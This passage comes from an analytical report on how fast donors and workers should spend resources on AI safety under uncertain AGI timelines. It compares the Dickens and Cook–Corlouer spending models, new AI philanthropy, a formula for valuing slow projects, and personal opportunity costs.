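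Nearsightedness is also a weaker objection to direct work than it was, because researchers can now experiment on models that resemble the ones they worry about. It is still an objection to many slow projects, since a person designing an institute for the politics of 2045 can foresee those politics little better than Ord could foresee 2026. His answer was to build general-purpose resources, such as money, political influence and committed supporters, which people can use for whatever proves important. This favours an institute with a broad mandate, although a broad mandate also makes value drift harder to spot.

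When the Effective Altruism Forum featured the paper again in 2026, one commenter thought the community had repeatedly drained talent and money from good sources of growth over the past decade. Ord had allowed for some early research, since a field with no results struggles to win academic respect or funding. Nobody has measured whether the field struck the right balance between research and growth, which would be hard because the researchers who produced the early results also attracted many of the later recruits.

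### Two models of how fast to spend

Donors can save money for later but workers can't save hours, so the timing of donations needs a separate analysis. Michael Dickens built a simple model in which all the donors who care about AI safety share one pool of capital. Once a decade, they decide how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. In the model, everyone dies if AGI arrives before they have funded enough research. Otherwise, humanity survives and the donors can spend whatever is left on other good things.

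The best plan in this model depends strongly on the median date for AGI:

| Median wait for AGI | Best rate of spending |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI has not come |
| About 30 years | A peak of about 3% a year |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) reached much higher figures with a more detailed model. The model divides spending between research, which includes technical knowledge and trained people, and influence over whoever develops AGI. Together, these determine how well prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most in the middle and very little at either end. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest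 chance of success, averaged over the possible dates of AGI.

Spending has steeply diminishing returns within any one year:

research gained in a year ∝ (money spent on research that year)^0.3

Doubling the year's budget buys only 23% more research, and spreading a sum evenly over ten years buys five times as much as spending it all in one year. Influence has even steeper diminishing returns. It also loses half its value in about 2.8 years, and competition makes it more expensive over time. However, Cook and Corlouer assume that unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%, which is a strong reason to save.

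The table gives their approximate average rates of spending for 2022 to 2030. If AGI had arrived in 2022, its chance of going well would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case, and 4% in the hard case.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% a year | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field was spending at most 3% of its capital a year. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near but slower spending if it is far off. This is probably because small sums achieve little at first, so a funder with time does better to save until there is enough money to reach the level where further spending achieves much more.

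The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admits he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. When he let nearly all of them vary at random, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. When the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% after that. These results came from few samples, but they are a better guide than the 35% because they don't depend on knowing how hard the problem is.

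### Why the models disagree

Dickens gives value to money left over after AGI, which is a reason to hold some back, while Cook and Corlouer give it none. This probably explains much of the difference between their results, because the share spent each decade was also much larger in an earlier version of Dickens's model that left out the value of leftover money. Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly at any scale, so a donor loses nothing by waiting and then spending a fortune at once, whereas in Cook and Corlouer's model a late rush of spending wastes most of the money.

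Both models assume that one funder controls all the money and that spending can't change the date of AGI. The first assumption is wrong for a patient donor surrounded by impatient ones, which is the situation Trammell has in mind. Someone who wants to pay for a campaign to slow AI down would reject the second. Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is how it handles research that other people pay for, especially if AGI is far off.

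The models are more relevant to institutions when the scarce resource is people, skills and trust rather than money. Dickens modeled a field that starts with 1% of the workforce it needs and can grow by 20% a year, with a median AGI date of 2050. The best plan in that model was to only recruit and train until 2050. This means giving up on every future in which AGI arrives earlier, because the field would still be too small to succeed in most of them.

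Cook and Corlouer's alternative model is less extreme. The funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills and trust, and can use some of it each year on direct work that soon goes out of date. At first, the best plan uses no more than about 3% of the stock a year if the median forecast for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. Cook and Corlouer warn that these rates are low partly because they assume AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the first few years. Few people who work on AI safety would accept that assumption in December 2026.

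### What shorter forecasts do to the results

Cook and Corlouer's shortest forecast gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. That was much earlier than the Metaculus median in 2022, which was 2040, but it is now more conservative than the AI Futures Project's forecast. A donor who still expects AGI around 2030 has four years to prepare instead of eight, so the best spending rate is probably higher than the 25–35% in the table.

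Dickens has also changed his approach. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) calculates how fast to give away his charitable fund, which he assumes will be useless after the singularity. If he knew the date, he would give equal amounts each year until then, since early gifts can compound and later ones rest on better information. If AI were equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten, he would spread half the fund over five years and half over ten, giving 15% of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a full range of possible dates and a median of seven years, he would give about 20% in the first year and less each year after.

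The same method gives a higher figure for the invented forecast at the start of this report, which has a median of four years. The donor would give about 30% of the fund in 2027, compared with 25% for someone who planned only for the median. The extra 5 points come from the 30% chance that the milestone arrives within two years, which the median doesn't reflect.

Dickens left out investment returns because he expects only about 5% a year after inflation. The commenter OscarD suggested 50–100% a year, based on the record of funds that bet on AI. The choice of figure can reverse the advice. If there is a 10% chance that money becomes useless during the year, a dollar kept for that year loses 5.5% of its value on average with a 5% return, but gains 35% with a 50% return. Dickens replied that shares that have done very well for three to five years have tended to underperform the market afterwards.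 OscarD's stronger argument was that AI and robotics might grow from about 3% of the world's capital to most of it. However, this assumes an intelligence explosion, and today's shareholders may not own the companies that benefit.

### What the new AI wealth does to them

Cook and Corlouer started with $4 billion for AI risk, but the founders of AI companies may soon have far more to give. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's listing in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which would be worth $112 billion at that price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Cook and Corlouer assumed that 15% of effective altruist money would go to AI risk. The same share of these two sums would be $28 billion.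 Spending 5% of that each year would come to $1.4 billion, and spending 35% would come to $9.8 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving expected to commit just over $1 billion in 2026.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, a richer funder should also spend a larger percentage of its money, because it can reach the steep part of the curve immediately. Starting with ten times as much money raises the chance of success, after discounting, from about 32% to 67%.

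Much of this wealth may never reach a charity. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing, and that the founders can withdraw their pledges. More than half of the wealth Cook and Corlouer counted in October 2022 belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month.

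Charities can also hold on to the money they receive. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those grants equal about 0.025% of the holdings, less than a hundredth of even the cautious rates in these models, though OpenAI was restructuring for much of the year. Nan Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* estimates $37 billion a year of new giving by assuming that donors made wealthy by OpenAI and Anthropic will aim to spend 10% annually.

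A funder who wanted to spend 30% a year might not find enough people to spend it on. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is now the main limit on its work, and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. Neither model includes such a limit. If staff time is the limit, the best use of extra money may be to shorten the shortage by funding things like training programmes and experienced managers, which take a few years to produce results.

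### An illustrative formula

The models tell a funder how fast to spend but not whether to choose a particular slow project. A simple formula can help with that. Suppose a project would pay off in year 10. Let S be the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then, and k the share of the project's value that survives if it has. As a fraction of what the project would achieve if AI never interfered, its expected value is:

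S + (1 − S) × k

The undisturbed project has to be better than the immediate alternative by a factor of 1 divided by this fraction. An institution may also lose its purpose before year 10. If the chance of this is 2% a year, MacAskill's upper limit, the institution has an 82% chance of keeping its purpose until then, so the expected value has to be multiplied by 0.82. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

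| S | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 0, with 2% yearly loss | k = 0.5, with 2% yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 times | 1.6 times | 4.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 1.1 times | 1.05 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

The three values of S roughly match the forecasts of Kokotajlo (0.25), Ord (0.55) and the 43 superforecasters (0.9). Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November revision should probably use a figure below 0.25. At S = 0.1 and k = 0, the project has to be ten times better than direct safety work.

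People who expect AI soon have the most to gain from asking how much of a project's value would survive it. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 means the project must be only 1.6 times as good as the alternative for them, instead of 4 times, but hardly changes the requirement for a sceptic. If k is above 1, the early arrival of AI makes the project more valuable. In the invented figures for the command rule, k averaged 1.15, so with S at 0.25 the rule would have to be only 0.9 times as good as the alternative.

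That result applies only to a rule already in force. If AI arrives in year 3, a project due in year 10 is still a set of plans and a partly hired staff. Suppose an institution would keep 60% of its value if AI arrived after it started operating, but in two-thirds of the early-arrival cases AI would come before then. Then k is one-third of 0.6, or 0.2. Speeding up the first stage of a project can therefore raise k more than making the finished institution more resilient.

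A person who can't choose between forecasts should average S across them, then use that average to calculate how much better the project has to be. With k = 0 and equal weight on S values of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.9, the average is 0.57, so the project has to be about 1.8 times better. Calculating the requirement for each forecast and then averaging the results gives 2.3 times, which would wrongly rule out some good projects.

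The formula also treats the benefit as arriving all at once. Cook's *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* uses a more realistic approach for charities that help people alive today. It assumes that fast projects help only in their first year, while the benefits of slow ones "wash out" at a rate the user chooses. A similar calculation shows how the value of making an institution more durable depends on the chance of AI. An institution that does equal good every year and has a 2% yearly chance of losing its purpose can expect about 50 useful years without AI. A 10% yearly chance of AI that makes it worthless reduces this to about eight. Halving the 2% risk would then add less than one useful year, but it would add about seventeen if the yearly chance of AI were only 1%.

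Direct safety work should be judged as strictly as the slow project. It can fail, address the wrong danger or duplicate what a company would have done anyway, and its expected value should account for all of these possibilities. Someone who thinks early work has extra leverage, for reasons such as Delaney's, should include that leverage in the same estimate.

### What each person gives up

Opportunity cost is what the same person or money would otherwise have achieved. It can differ so much from person to person that two people with the same forecast and the same project should make opposite choices.

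Suppose a governance institute would achieve 6 units of good if nothing disturbed it. With S at 0.25, k at 0 and a 2% yearly loss, it is worth about 1.2 units on average. A university administrator who would achieve 1 unit in a junior safety job would therefore do more good by founding the institute. But direct work is the better choice for an experienced safety researcher who would achieve 5 units there, because the institute would be worth only 4.4 units even with S at 0.9.

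A researcher can't save this year's hours for 2032, so leaving direct work means losing research now. But some slow work makes up for that loss quickly. Suppose a researcher gives up a year to train four people, each of whom then does half as much research as the researcher did. Their work makes up for the lost year six months after they start, or after a year if half of them would have entered the field anyway. That leaves enough time if the researcher expects transformative AI in 2030, but not if they expect it in early 2028. Founding an institute that takes six years to become useful means giving up much more direct work.

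A large donor should compare the slow project with the last grant the money would otherwise fund, not with the best one. If Cook and Corlouer's exponent for research is right and nothing else has changed, a sixfold increase in yearly spending cuts the value of the next dollar to about 29% of what it was. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If a slow project had to be 4 times as good as the last grant of 2024 to win money that year, it would then need to be only about 1.1 times as good as that same grant to win money in 2026.

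The true fall is probably smaller, because the field now has more people and organisations able to use money. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for one new alignment organisation, Resolution, suggesting it still sees large opportunities. But Asterisk introduced its discussion of the new AI money by warning that it will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it.

What else a donation could fund also depends on who gives it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Groups that campaign for a pause in AI development are also unlikely to receive much from people who own AI shares. A donor with no ties to the industry can fund both, so by endowing a professorship instead, that donor gives up more than one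 would guess from the size of the field's budget. A newly rich Anthropic executive may give up less by endowing the same professorship.

The choice seems easiest for people who build institutions but have no safety skills. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) describes a biologist in their thirties, working on cures for chronic lung disease, who expected that superintelligence might come soon but had neither the technical skills nor the convictions about policy to do anything about it. For someone like this, a good project in their own field may be a better option than a mediocre safety job, even if AI might overtake the project.

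But AI safety also lacks people who can build institutions. Coefficient Giving launched a programme, Project Tailwind, to find founders for ambitious new safety organisations. If the university administrator could achieve 4 units by running one of them, the institute, worth 1.2, would no longer be the better choice. An administrator should find out what such organisations would offer before concluding that having no technical training makes the decision simple.

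### When the options do not compete

A slow project takes nothing from direct safety work if it uses only resources that direct work can't get. Anthropic has said that its public benefit fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). A university institute endowed by the fund would therefore take no money from a campaign for an AI law, though it might hire away the campaign's policy analysts.

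Some projects have long-term value and would also help during a period of rapid AI progress. Jackson Wagner, replying to the biologist, suggested looking for options between ordinary global health charities and technical safety research. One was to reform clinical trials so that treatments discovered with AI reach patients sooner. A biologist is well placed to work on that, and it would help patients even if AI progress stalled. Other suggestions included easing international tensions and improving how democracies make decisions. These would be useful over a century, and they might also reduce the chance of a war or a seizure of power while AI is advancing quickly.

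Some institutions could produce results sooner. For example, Coefficient Giving made an initial $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after their first conversation. The institute could produce useful research within a year or two, and could train people for decades if transformative AI takes longer.

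Starting the slowest stage of a project early can also require few people. A small team could draft the statute for an AI inspectorate in 2027 while most of its supporters continue with urgent work, and hire inspectors only if a legislature becomes interested. The two kinds of work would start to compete then, because experienced inspectors would have to come from the small group of people who test models now. A legislature with time for only one AI bill before an election might also have to choose between a permanent inspectorate and an emergency power to stop a training run.
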